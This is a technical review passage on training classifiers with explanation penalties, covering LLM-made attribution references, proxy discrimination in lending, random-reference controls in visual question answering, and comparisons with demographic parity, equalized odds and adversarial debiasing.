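A large language model can produce word-level references for a smaller one without any human marking. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) does this for classifiers that sort customers' requests. The large model gets a request together with a list of the possible categories. The method removes words at random, asks the model each time how probable the correct category is, and finds the word scores α that best reproduce its answers:

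minimise Σᵢ (zᵢ − Σⱼ αⱼ mᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ αⱼ²

Here mᵢⱼ is 1 if word j is still present in version i and 0 otherwise. The score zᵢ is −1/log p, where p is the probability of the correct category, so zᵢ is 1.4 when p is 50% and 9.5 when p is 90%. The last term keeps the word scores small.

The list of categories is meant to solve a problem with simpler references. LIME, an established method that also removes words and fits a weighted sum, often highlights words that similar categories share. In "check when my alarm is set", it might highlight "alarm" and "set", which also appear in requests to set an alarm, rather than "check", which separates the two categories. An ordinary classifier most often confused the categories whose LIME keywords overlapped most, so training on these references could make the confusion worse.

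The final version combines the new reference with LIME's and integrated gradients from a small model trained on the same data. It either averages the three or takes the highest score for each word. The table shows accuracy after training with five examples per category.

| Reference | HWU64 | Banking77 | Clinc150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 74.0 | 88.0 |
| Integrated gradients only | 77.0 | 79.1 | 89.6 |
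| All three combined | 79.1 | 78.6 | 89.7 |

All the references helped, but the combination was clearly better than integrated gradients on only one dataset. With the full Banking77 training set, the combined reference raised accuracy from 92.6% to 93.5%. On requests altered with misleading keywords, it raised accuracy from 70.3% to 85.0%. The second gain may be partly due to the test's design, because the researchers chose the misleading keywords with their own attribution method.

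None of these tests involved social bias. There, the approach has the same weakness as ALIGN's learned masks, because it favours whatever helps to predict the label. For example, if removing "gay" lowered a large model's score for "toxic" by 0.3 in every version of a comment, the fitted score for "gay" would be close to 0.3, and training would push the smaller classifier to rely on the word. Integrated gradients from a model trained on the same data would have a similar fault, and the paper acknowledges that these references inherit that model's biases.

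Machine annotators can nevertheless agree well with people about labels. *PersonaHate* (2026) compared the combined labels of six machine judges with those of three people on 400 posts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.727 between the machine labels and the human majority, and averaged 0.411 between pairs of people. This comparison favors the machines, because a majority vote cancels out some individual errors and is easier to agree with than a single person. Jakobsen and colleagues' results also show that agreement on labels doesn't mean the reasons match.

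### People who check machine-made references

A developer could have people review machine-made references and reject the bad ones. This assumes that reviewers keep their own judgement after seeing the machine's reasons. Palta and colleagues tested something close to this assumption with 100 common-sense questions, each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People rated how plausible each answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows how the average rating changed compared with ratings made without an argument.

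| Argument shown | Social IQa: correct answers | Social IQa: wrong answers | CommonsenseQA: correct answers | CommonsenseQA: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Arguments for wrong answers made them seem more plausible, and arguments against correct answers lowered their ratings by more than a point. Showing people both sides didn't restore their original view of the correct answers. Even arguments for correct answers lowered their ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious may make people doubt it.

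They also report an anchoring effect, where answers with high initial ratings changed less, but their regression doesn't establish this. It predicts the change in rating, counting falls as negative, so its negative coefficients mean that high ratings tended to fall and low ones to rise. Chance alone would produce some of that pattern, because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, and ratings that are high partly by luck tend to be lower the next time. Reviewers with firm initial opinions may therefore be less resistant to the arguments than "anchoring" suggests.

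The experiment used written arguments about everyday situations, and highlighted words may be less persuasive than those arguments. Still, a reviewer who sees "refugees" highlighted as a reason to flag a post may accept that reason more readily than someone who starts with an unmarked post. Developers could reduce this risk by having reviewers highlight a sample of posts before they see the machine's version. This would bring back the cost of human annotation, but only for the sample.

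### Common reasons and justified reasons

Annotators who highlight words report what led them to a label. Someone who highlights "refugees" in a hateful post doesn't necessarily believe that mentioning refugees should count against a post. Even if every annotator highlighted the same word, their agreement would show only that the reason is common, and a common reason can be a shared prejudice. To decide whether the reason is justified, someone has to ask whether a decision-maker ought to use it.

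A lecture by Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, *Understanding and Accounting for Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes two approaches to fairness in decision-making. The normative approach prescribes how people ought to make decisions, as anti-discrimination law does when it separates sensitive characteristics from others. The descriptive approach studies what people consider fair. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. For example, a father's criminal history is not a sensitive attribute like race or gender, but many people might object to a court using it to decide whether his son gets bail.

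Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, took the descriptive approach to predictions of criminal risk. A related paper, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turns people's moral judgements about each input into a measure of procedural fairness and looks for the best trade-off between that measure and accuracy. The procedural fairness measures described earlier instead compare explanations across groups. People's moral judgements about inputs would suit an explanation penalty better than highlights do, because researchers ask people directly whether a reason is acceptable.

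The answers still depend on who takes part. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that political views and personal experience with bail decisions significantly influence which inputs people consider fair. Participants in such studies are also far from representative of the world's population. The systematic review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) covers 39 studies, of which 23 collected data only in the United States and almost all the others in Western democracies.

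Surveys are worth running because they can give affected people a say. But a majority can approve of a reason that harms a minority, and anti-discrimination law exists partly to prevent that. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) explain in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* that US law often forbids direct use of characteristics such as race. It can also prohibit a practice that never mentions race but affects racial groups unequally, unless the organisation has a justification such as "business necessity".

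In one example, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than men. Women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates, and the admissions process was found to be legal. A model of those decisions could therefore use an applicant's choice of department, even though that choice was related to gender.

This exception is hard to limit. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that a company could call almost any input a necessity if it improves predictions. Proxies for race often improve predictions, particularly when past decisions were discriminatory. The law usually states clearly which characteristics are prohibited, but courts decide case by case which related inputs are acceptable, so no fixed list of columns could record those decisions in advance.

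### A disputed case: postcode in lending

Lenders in the United States have denied services to people in certain neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining that excluded some racial groups. Grabowicz and colleagues use a simple model of interest rates to examine it. The version here adds a small effect for the postcode itself and uses invented weights:

past rate = base rate − salary − 0.2 × postcode − race

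All three inputs have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. "Postcode" is higher for wealthier areas, and "race" is higher for white applicants, who therefore paid less. The correlation between postcode and race is 0.5, and salary is unrelated to either. If the lender removes race and trains a model on these past rates, the weight on postcode grows from 0.2 to 0.7. The additional 0.5 comes from postcode acting as a proxy for race.

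A developer who put postcode on a list of forbidden inputs would set its target attribution to zero. A strong enough penalty would stop the model from using postcode as a proxy, but also from using any legitimate information it contains.

The lender's clerks might give a very different reference. If asked to mark their reasons, they would probably mark salary and perhaps postcode. They would have a strong incentive to leave out race, although it affected their rates as much as salary did. If they marked postcode and the penalty applied only to unmarked inputs, the model could keep the full weight of 0.7 on postcode.

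A machine-made reference would probably support that weight too, because postcode helps predict the past rates. The lender could make the same point to argue business necessity. But predicting a discriminatory rate is different from predicting whether someone will repay, so the lender would need to show that postcode predicts repayment among applicants with similar salaries and credit histories. A court might still have to decide whether the benefit justified the unequal effect.

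Members of the public could reasonably disagree about whether postcode is a fair input. Grabowicz and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to consider an input fair when it reflects a choice. Some people see an address as a choice, while others attribute it to low income or past segregation. Survey results on postcode would therefore depend partly on whom the researchers asked.

As a compromise, Grabowicz and colleagues propose removing the influence of race while preserving the influence that each other input had on the original decisions. Here the weight on postcode would return to 0.2. Most explanation penalties can't express this because their references only mark an input as relevant or irrelevant, without specifying how much influence it should have.

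The compromise depends on the original weight of 0.2 being acceptable. Clerks who couldn't see an applicant's race might have used the postcode as a substitute, which would make even this smaller weight discriminatory. In that case, Grabowicz and colleagues would first remove the influence of race from the postcode, but someone must decide that the postcode needs this treatment. Even if the weight matched the real risk of default, people could still disagree about whether a reliable borrower should pay more because of where they live.

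## What a corrected explanation does and does not prove

After training with an explanation penalty, a network's explanations usually match the reference better, and its accuracy or fairness sometimes improves too. These results do not prove that the supplied reasons caused the improvement, or that the network no longer depends on whatever the penalty suppressed.

### Random reasons can work as well as real ones

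The clearest test comes from visual question answering, in which a network answers questions about photographs. Such networks often guess from the question alone. If "tennis" is the usual answer to questions about sports in the training data, a network can do well without using the picture. The VQA-CP benchmark exposes this guessing by distributing answers differently in the training and test questions.

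HINT and SCR train networks to rely on the regions of a picture that people consider important. HINT penalises the network when its gradients rank the regions differently from a map of where people looked. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. Both raise accuracy on VQA-CP by eight or nine percentage points.

To find out why, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, 2020) repeated the training with deliberately bad references. One version reversed people's importance scores, so that the least relevant regions became the target. Another used random scores, and a third replaced the random scores with new ones on every pass through the data. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. On the ordinary test, answers have the same distribution as in training.

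| Reference | HINT: VQA-CP | SCR: VQA-CP | HINT: ordinary test | SCR: ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| From people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

The bad references worked as well as the good ones on VQA-CP. All versions did worse on the ordinary test, and accuracy on the VQA-CP training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the penalties act as regularisation, a general restraint on how closely a network fits its training data. This weakens the links the network has learned between questions and answers, which helps only when those links no longer hold.

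They confirmed this with a loss that uses no reference at all:

loss = BCE(scores, correct answers) + BCE(scores, 0)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) compares the network's score for each possible answer with a target. The second term sets every target to zero, even for the correct answer. For a correct answer with score p, the two terms add up to −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, so the loss discourages confidence even when the network is right. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the data gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP, about the same as HINT and SCR.

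Networks trained with the human references relied on a relevant region more often than networks trained with the other references. But even with the human references, the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that such experiments underestimate good references because the human references are noisy. Researchers often identify the relevant objects by their position in the picture, which also picks up neighbouring objects. In one dataset, matching by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning marked 2.6. Many test questions also concerned objects that the network's input didn't properly represent, so no method could have answered them for the right reason. Random references may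 therefore work as well as human ones partly because the human ones are poor.

In simpler settings, the content of the reference clearly matters. When Ross and colleagues penalised the corners of their toy images, the network learned the top-row rule, and when they penalised everything except the corners, it learned the corner rule. General regularisation could not explain why the learned rule depended on which region was penalised. For social bias, the evidence is less clear. The entropy penalty of Attanasio and colleagues uses no reference rationale, yet it did about as well as a word list on English posts about women, so some of the word list's benefit could also come from regularisation.

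### Better results on unfamiliar data

A network that relies on good reasons should perform better on data from a new source, where misleading cues from the training data may no longer work. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *ER-TEST* with language models that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained the models on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews with highlighted words, and tested them on Amazon product reviews, Yelp business reviews and full-length film reviews. The explanation penalty was the mean absolute difference between the attributions and the highlights. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

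| Training | SST (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Gradient × input, highlights | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Gradient × input, list of sentiment words | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention, highlights | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |

Accuracy barely changed on familiar reviews but rose on all three unfamiliar collections. The models also did better on contrast sets, where people edit a review so that the correct answer changes. With gradient × input, the share of cases in which a model classified the original and every edited version correctly rose from 73.9% to 81.5%. Results were mixed on template-based tests of abilities such as handling negation or typing errors. A third kind of attribution, produced by a separately trained component, often made results worse.

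These gains don't necessarily come from the content of the highlights. When Joshi and colleagues used highlights for a random 5% of the training sentences, accuracy on the long film reviews was 92.4%. It was 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50%, and 95.5% with all of them. If the model were learning what matters from the highlights, accuracy should rise more steadily, although with three runs per setting, much of the variation could be due to chance.

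Their comparison of annotation times raises a similar question. Starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, they found that highlighting 16 sentences, which they estimate takes 30 minutes, helped about as much on average as labelling 615 new ones, which they estimate takes 24 hours. They present this as evidence that highlighting is efficient, but 16 sentences contain very little information about which words matter in reviews, so regularisation or chance seems at least as likely to explain the improvement. On the contrast sets, highlighting the 16 sentences raised the share of fully correct cases only from 71.8% to 72.2%.

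Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked whether the models had changed what they relied on. They used the same type of model and the same training sentences, with 15 runs per setting. They penalised one attribution method at a time, then explained the models with methods the loss had not acted on, including DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through all the network's layers.

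They also trained some models with a strict limit on the explanation loss instead of an ordinary penalty. These models minimised the task loss while keeping the explanation loss close to the lowest value the network could reach. In the table, "match" is the percentage chance that a highlighted SST word has a higher attribution than one that isn't highlighted. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers, while plain attention here uses only the last layer.

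| Attribution in the loss | Its match before → after | DecompX match | F1, SST test | F1, long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Attention, ordinary penalty | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Attention rollout, ordinary penalty | 27.9 → 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| Gradient × input, ordinary penalty | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 91.1 |
| Attention, strict limit | 35.6 → 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
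| Attention rollout, strict limit | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Gradient × input, strict limit | 50.7 → 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 |

The ordinary penalty on attention made the attention weights match the highlights far better but hardly changed the DecompX scores. The models did slightly better on unfamiliar reviews without any clear sign that they relied more on the highlighted words. Only the strict limit on attention rollout or gradient × input changed the DecompX scores noticeably, and those models did worse on both familiar and unfamiliar reviews. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on the highlighted words doesn't seem to cause the improvement on unfamiliar data.

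The results suggest that the penalty mainly prevents bad runs. Without it, scores on the long film reviews varied widely, and a few poor runs lowered the average. This may also explain why the gain from penalising attention was only 2.1 points here, compared with 6.4 points in Joshi and colleagues' three runs, although one study measured F1 and the other accuracy.

The loss of accuracy under the strict limit could come from incomplete highlights. Hong and colleagues prove that, on familiar data, the best model limited to some of the relevant evidence can't have a lower expected error than the best model that uses all of it. The SST highlights came from a rule applied to older phrase-by-phrase ratings, so they may have left out useful words. Ferreira and colleagues also studied only one task and one type of model. Their references specified which words to use, whereas a reference that only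 rules out identity words lets the model use everything else and so might not reduce accuracy as much.

A developer can't easily tell which of these models will do well on new data. Neither F1 on familiar reviews nor the match with the highlights predicted F1 on unfamiliar reviews, even when the match was measured on the unfamiliar reviews.

### What a proper control looks like

A control should keep everything about the training the same except the content of the reference. To test a penalty on 25 group names, for example, a developer could train a second set of models with a penalty on 25 randomly chosen words that are equally common, using the same loss and the same procedure for choosing the weight λ. If the random list reduced false alarms on harmless posts about minorities as much as the real list did, the choice of words would not explain the improvement. For highlighted text, the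 developer could give each post the highlights of another post, keeping the number of highlighted words the same.

Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on the training data as well as the test data, because a model that used better evidence shouldn't have to do much worse on its training questions. They also want datasets in which the correct evidence is known for every example. A developer should also test a penalty with no reference, such as the entropy penalty, and do enough training runs to distinguish a small effect from chance.

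Some recent studies include parts of such a control. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tested explanations included with the examples in a language model's prompt, without any training. Replacing them with explanations from a different dataset consistently reduced performance. Swapping explanations between examples in the same dataset had mixed effects, with clear drops on some datasets. Some of an explanation's benefit may therefore come from its topic and style, even when its reasoning belongs to another example.

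A model trained on written reasons might improve simply because it produces more text before it answers. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) describes a way to separate this effect from the effect of the reasons' content. It replaces each reason with meaningless placeholders, matching their number to the average length of the reasons in that dataset (between 32 and 55 placeholders). If a model improved equally with the placeholders, it would not be learning from the content.

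Another control reverses the order of the reason and the answer. *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026) used rewards to train a model to describe signs of manipulation in an image and then decide whether it was fake. Accuracy averaged 93.50% over six runs. It was 93.23% when the model gave its decision first, so that the description could not affect the decision, and 93.28% with no description. Reversing the order is a good test of whether the reasons contribute, but the difference of 0.27 points is smaller than the variation between runs. Describing first beat its baselines in five of six cases, which would happen about 11% of the time by chance.

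If highlights help because of what they contain, more informative highlights should help more. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this with four language models and six datasets, including HateXplain. They measured how informative highlights are by showing a model only the highlighted words:

sufficiency = P(correct label given the full text) − P(correct label given only the highlights)

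A sufficiency near zero means that the highlights alone are enough for the prediction. If the probability is 0.90 for the full text and 0.60 for the highlights alone, the sufficiency is 0.30, and the other words matter too. Kamp and colleagues then trained the models to match their attention to the highlights. The models did not gain more from this training when the highlights were sufficient. This training sometimes helped on unfamiliar topics, as it did for BERT, but the results varied between tasks and models.

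*CAMAL* (2026), which trains attention to match object outlines in images, reports a similar pattern. The attention became more accurate and more faithful, but the performance gains were modest and depended on the setting. Good references may still help, but a better explanation together with higher accuracy isn't enough to show that they do.

### How a proxy keeps half of a gap

Even when an explanation correctly shows that a model has stopped using a sensitive attribute, the decisions can still depend on it. Suppose past decisions gave people this score:

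score = merit + group

Group is coded as 0 or 1, and the two groups are equal in size. Merit is unrelated to group, so the gap of 1 between the groups' average scores is due entirely to discrimination. The data also contain a proxy for group, which equals group plus random noise with a variance of 0.25.

A linear model trained on all three inputs reproduces the scores exactly. It gives merit and group a weight of 1 and the proxy a weight of 0. Now suppose that an explanation penalty forces the weight on group to zero. The model can still predict part of the group's effect from the proxy. If the proxy has weight v, the average squared error is:

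error = 0.25 × (1 − v)² + 0.25 × v²

The first part comes from the group's effect that the model fails to reproduce, since a variable split equally between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25. The second part comes from the proxy's noise. The error is 0.25 if the model ignores the proxy (v = 0) and also if it treats the proxy as a perfect copy of the group (v = 1). It is lowest, at 0.125, when v = 0.5. The trained model is therefore:

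prediction = merit + 0.5 × proxy + 0.25

The proxy averages 1 higher in one group than in the other, so the average predictions for the two groups still differ by 0.5, half of the original gap.

Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion would all correctly give the group an attribution of exactly zero, because the model doesn't use that input. Individual unfairness would also be zero if a developer changed only the group and left the proxy as it was. In this example, the developer would have to compare the two groups' average predictions to find the remaining gap.

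More proxies make the problem worse, because their noise averages out. With k proxies of this quality and independent noise, k / (k + 1) of the gap remains, which is 75% for three proxies and 90% for nine. Real proxies, such as those in a browsing history, overlap and are often much noisier than these.

### Induced discrimination and a remedy

Grabowicz and colleagues use the term induced discrimination for cases where a new model changes how much a feature associated with the sensitive attribute influences decisions. The proxy here and the postcode in the earlier lending example both gain influence in this way.

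To restore the original weights, as they proposed for that lender, they let the model use the sensitive attribute during training and remove its influence afterwards. A full model, f, first learns from all the inputs, including group. To make a decision, the method computes the model's output for each possible group and averages the results according to the size of the groups:

prediction(x) = Σ_z P(z) × f(x, z)

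x stands for a person's other features and z for the group. In the example, the full model predicts merit + 0 for one group and merit + 1 for the other, so the average is merit + 0.5 for everyone. The proxy keeps its original weight of zero, and the gap disappears. The method requires people's group labels during training but not when it makes a decision.

The average squared error against the past scores is now 0.25, twice as high as when the model used the proxy. This increase is not a fault, because the earlier model's extra accuracy came from reproducing discrimination. But a developer who chose between the two models by accuracy on past decisions would choose the discriminatory one.

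Grabowicz and colleagues also developed a version that works through the training loss. It removes the sensitive attribute, trains a model in the usual way, and then continues training with a penalty on changes in influence:

penalty = Σᵢ average of (influence of feature i in the full model − its influence in the new model)²

The method calculates influence using either Shapley values or a related measure of how much the output changes when a feature changes. Its explanation penalty uses an amount of influence as the reference.

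The experiments used artificial data in which two features and a sensitive attribute affected the outcome equally. As the correlation between the first feature and the attribute increased, a model trained without the attribute relied more on that feature. Averaging over the groups kept the feature's influence nearly constant. It also gave a smaller demographic parity gap than dropping the attribute, although the method does not optimize for parity. The version with a penalty performed about the same as averaging, with slightly lower accuracy and a slightly smaller gap.

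In a second artificial dataset, the attribute had no effect on outcomes and the first feature was irrelevant. Some methods that enforce equal outcomes still began to use the irrelevant feature as its correlation with the attribute grew, because it helped them offset the difference between groups that came from a relevant feature.

On COMPAS, German Credit and Adult, averaging removed the influence of the sensitive attribute and preserved the influence of the two features most closely associated with it. (The researchers had strengthened the racial bias in COMPAS by removing 500 Black defendants who had not reoffended.) Most of the other methods produced smaller demographic parity gaps than averaging, but they either used the sensitive attribute or changed the influence of an associated feature, and they were significantly less accurate.

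All of these tests used logistic regression, so they don't show how well the remedy works for deep networks. The remedy also depends on the full model correctly separating the group's effect from that of its proxies. If a proxy were an exact copy of the group, the data could not show which of the two had influenced the past decisions.

The remedy can also preserve earlier discrimination. If employers' discrimination affected applicants' salaries, for example, the lender would first have to remove the effect of race from the salaries, as it might with postcodes. This requires knowing how that effect arose.

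### What attributions can still reveal

Models can also be trained so that their explanations show little reliance on a sensitive attribute, even though the models still depend on it. In their survey of fair explanations, Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations computed after training therefore can't certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They consider this limit permanent because data alone can't supply the causal assumptions needed to tell whether a sensitive attribute affects a model's reasoning. They also stress that fair explanations are not the same as a fair model.

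An explanation can still be useful without certifying anything. In the hate speech study described earlier, Wang and colleagues tested whether attributions could identify which individual predictions were biased. For each comment, they took the largest absolute attribution among the identity words and measured how it correlated with individual unfairness, separately for each group and predicted class.

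Occlusion worked best for BERT. For Qwen3-4B, the best methods were the L2 versions of the gradient, gradient × input and DeepLift, which compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input. The best methods' correlations were statistically significant in all, or all but one, of the combinations of group and class.

A test on 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions about comments that mention race shows the practical value most clearly. The table compares several ways of flagging biased predictions. A good method should flag predictions with higher individual unfairness.

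| Method | Predictions flagged | Average individual unfairness, flagged | Average individual unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half by gradient (L2) | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B asked whether the prediction was biased | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B asked whether the prediction was biased | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B asked for the five most important words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |

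In the last row, a prediction counts as flagged if the five words include an identity word. The gradient separated the two kinds of prediction far better than either language model did. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B flagged very few predictions, and those were less biased than the rest.

Part of this success comes from how the measures work. Occlusion blanks out an identity word and individual unfairness replaces it with another, so both measure how much the output depends on that word. Neither would detect a proxy elsewhere in the comment, such as a dialect associated with one group. The results therefore support using attributions to find predictions that depend on identity words, but not to rule out bias in general.

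Wang and colleagues then repeated the test on BERT models they had trained with explanation penalties to reduce racial bias. A penalty lowers the attributions of identity words, so those attributions might no longer track the remaining bias. The result depended on which attribution they had penalised and which they used for the check.

| Attribution used for the check | Ability to identify biased predictions after the penalty |
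|---|---|
| Occlusion | Little changed or better |
| Gradient (average or L2) | Little changed or better |
| Gradient × input (L2) | Little changed or better |
| DeepLift (average or L2) | Little changed or better |
| Attention-based methods | Much worse, especially after a penalty on attention |
| Integrated gradients | Worse after a penalty on a gradient-based attribution |

Dimanov and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in an earlier study of such penalties. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each study measured. Dimanov and colleagues measured only the size of the attributions, which can shrink even if a model is still biased, while Wang and colleagues tested whether more biased predictions still had larger attributions.

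A small invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose three predictions have individual unfairness of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their identity words have attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training with a penalty reduces the attributions to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 but leaves individual unfairness unchanged. The most biased prediction still has the largest attribution, but comparing the average attribution before and after training would suggest that the model had become ten times less biased.

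This also helps explain why attributions were not a reliable way to choose the fairest model. Wang and colleagues ranked seven versions of each BERT-type model and four of each larger language model by the average attribution of identity words on a validation set. The versions included ordinary models and ones trained or prompted to be less biased. They then compared these rankings with the models' individual unfairness on separate test data. Some attributions ranked the models well for one kind of bias, but none did so consistently.

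Measuring individual unfairness directly on the validation set worked better. For the larger language models, it ranked the versions perfectly. It also usually took less computation, since it only requires running the model on comments with the identity words swapped. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes how a model's attributions behave, so scores can't be compared across models even when they can be compared within one. They advise against using attributions to choose between models.

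Predicting the gaps between groups in accuracy, false positives and false negatives was harder. Neither the attributions nor the same gaps measured on the validation set ranked the models better than chance. The validation sets had only 500 comments each for race and gender and 200 for religion, which may be too few to estimate such gaps reliably. A developer choosing between models by their group gaps would probably need a much larger sample, whichever explanations are available.

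## Comparison with direct fairness penalties

Fairness penalties, the rival approach, act on outcomes instead of reasons. Li and colleagues give the two usual versions for a network f and two groups:

demographic parity penalty = | average f(x) in group 0 − average f(x) in group 1 |

equalized odds penalty = Σ_y | average f(x) in group 0 with label y − average f(x) in group 1 with label y |

Training adds one of them, multiplied by a weight λ, to the task loss.

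Suppose a lender's model gives men an average approval score of 0.60 and women 0.45. The demographic parity penalty is the difference, 0.15. Among people who later repaid, the averages are 0.75 for men and 0.70 for women, and among those who defaulted they are 0.30 and 0.20. The equalized odds penalty is the sum of these two gaps, 0.05 + 0.10, which is also 0.15.

Both penalties compare average scores instead of decisions, because a decision switches abruptly from "reject" to "approve" and provides no useful gradient. Equal average scores don't guarantee equal approval rates. If every man scores 0.4, while half of the women score 0.1 and the other half 0.7, both groups average 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender would approve half of the women and none of the men.

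A fairness penalty requires no attributions, so training needs only the ordinary gradient. But in Li and colleagues' experiment on the Adult census data, the higher penalty weights that closed most of the gap also lowered accuracy considerably.

### Adversarial debiasing

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, replaced the formula with a second network, the adversary. The adversary learns to predict a person's group from the main network's prediction, and the main network learns to predict the label while making the adversary fail. If the adversary receives only the prediction, the aim is demographic parity. If it also receives the true label, the aim is equalized odds, because the prediction then helps the adversary only when it contains information about the group that the label doesn't.

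At each step, training moves the main network's parameters in the opposite direction to:

g_P − (the part of g_P that lies along g_A) − α g_A

Here g_P is the gradient of the main network's loss, g_A is the gradient of the adversary's loss, and α sets how strongly the main network works against the adversary. Suppose there are two parameters, g_P is (0.5, 1), g_A is (1, 0) and α is 0.3. The part of g_P along g_A is (0.5, 0), so the result is (−0.3, 1). A step in the opposite direction lowers the main network's loss and raises the adversary's. Without the middle term, the result would be (0.2, 1), and the step would help the adversary by lowering its loss along with the main network's.

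Zhang and colleagues proved that the method achieves its aim if training converges and the adversary predicts the group as well as its inputs allow, but no better than it would without the model's prediction. Their argument about convergence relies on assumptions that they acknowledge most neural networks don't meet.

Training was difficult. Models intended to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult dataset often ended up closer to demographic parity, until the researchers increased α gradually during training. The table shows their final result for predicting who earns more than $50,000. The last row comes from the counts they report.

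| Measure | Women: before | Women: after | Men: before | Men: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Predicted to be high earners | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

The error rates for men and women became almost equal, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the model identified only two more of the 590 high-earning women, 327 instead of 325. The gap in false negative rates narrowed because the model missed more high-earning men, and the gap in false positive rates narrowed partly because it wrongly classified more women as high earners.

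Other researchers have had mixed results with the method. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports that it left a demographic parity gap of 16.3 percentage points on Adult (standard deviation 7.5) and was less accurate than an ordinary parity penalty. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports almost equal positive prediction rates between groups on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, with ratios of 1.00, 1.03 and 1.00. The method is sensitive to its settings, which may explain part of the difference.

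### When merit differs between groups

Explanation penalties and fairness penalties can pull a model in opposite directions. Suppose a model predicts a score from two inputs, merit and group, where group is 0 or 1:

prediction = merit + w × group

Average merit is 0.4 higher in group 1, and past decisions gave that group a further, undeserved 0.2. Ordinary training reproduces the past decisions with w = 0.2, so the average predictions differ by 0.6. The table shows what each penalty does if it is strong enough and the weight on merit stays at 1.

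| Training | Weight on group, w | Gap in average predictions | Effect on two people with equal merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.6 | Group 1 gets 0.2 more |
| Explanation penalty on group | 0 | 0.4 | Same prediction |
| Demographic parity penalty | −0.4 | 0 | Group 1 gets 0.4 less |
| Equalized odds penalty | 0.2 | 0.6 | Group 1 gets 0.2 more |

The explanation penalty removes the unfair bonus and leaves the difference in merit. The parity penalty closes the whole gap, but only by making the model use group membership against group 1. The equalized odds penalty changes nothing, because it treats the past decisions as correct, and a model that reproduces them exactly has no errors to equalise. (If training could also change the weight on merit, the explanation penalty would leave a gap slightly above 0.4, because merit is now a weak proxy for group.)

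Whether −0.4 is unfair depends on what "merit" measures. If merit is a test score that overstates the ability of people in group 1 by 0.4, a weight of −0.4 corrects the error, and the explanation penalty would leave it in the predictions for that group. The data look the same whether the weight is unfair or corrects an error, so the model can't distinguish the two cases.

Zhang and colleagues produced the same effect in an artificial dataset. The inputs were the group, r, and an imperfect measurement, u, that averaged 1 higher in one group than in the other. An ordinary logistic model learned a logit of about 0.7u + 0.7r. After adversarial training for demographic parity, the logit was 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels the average difference in u between the groups.

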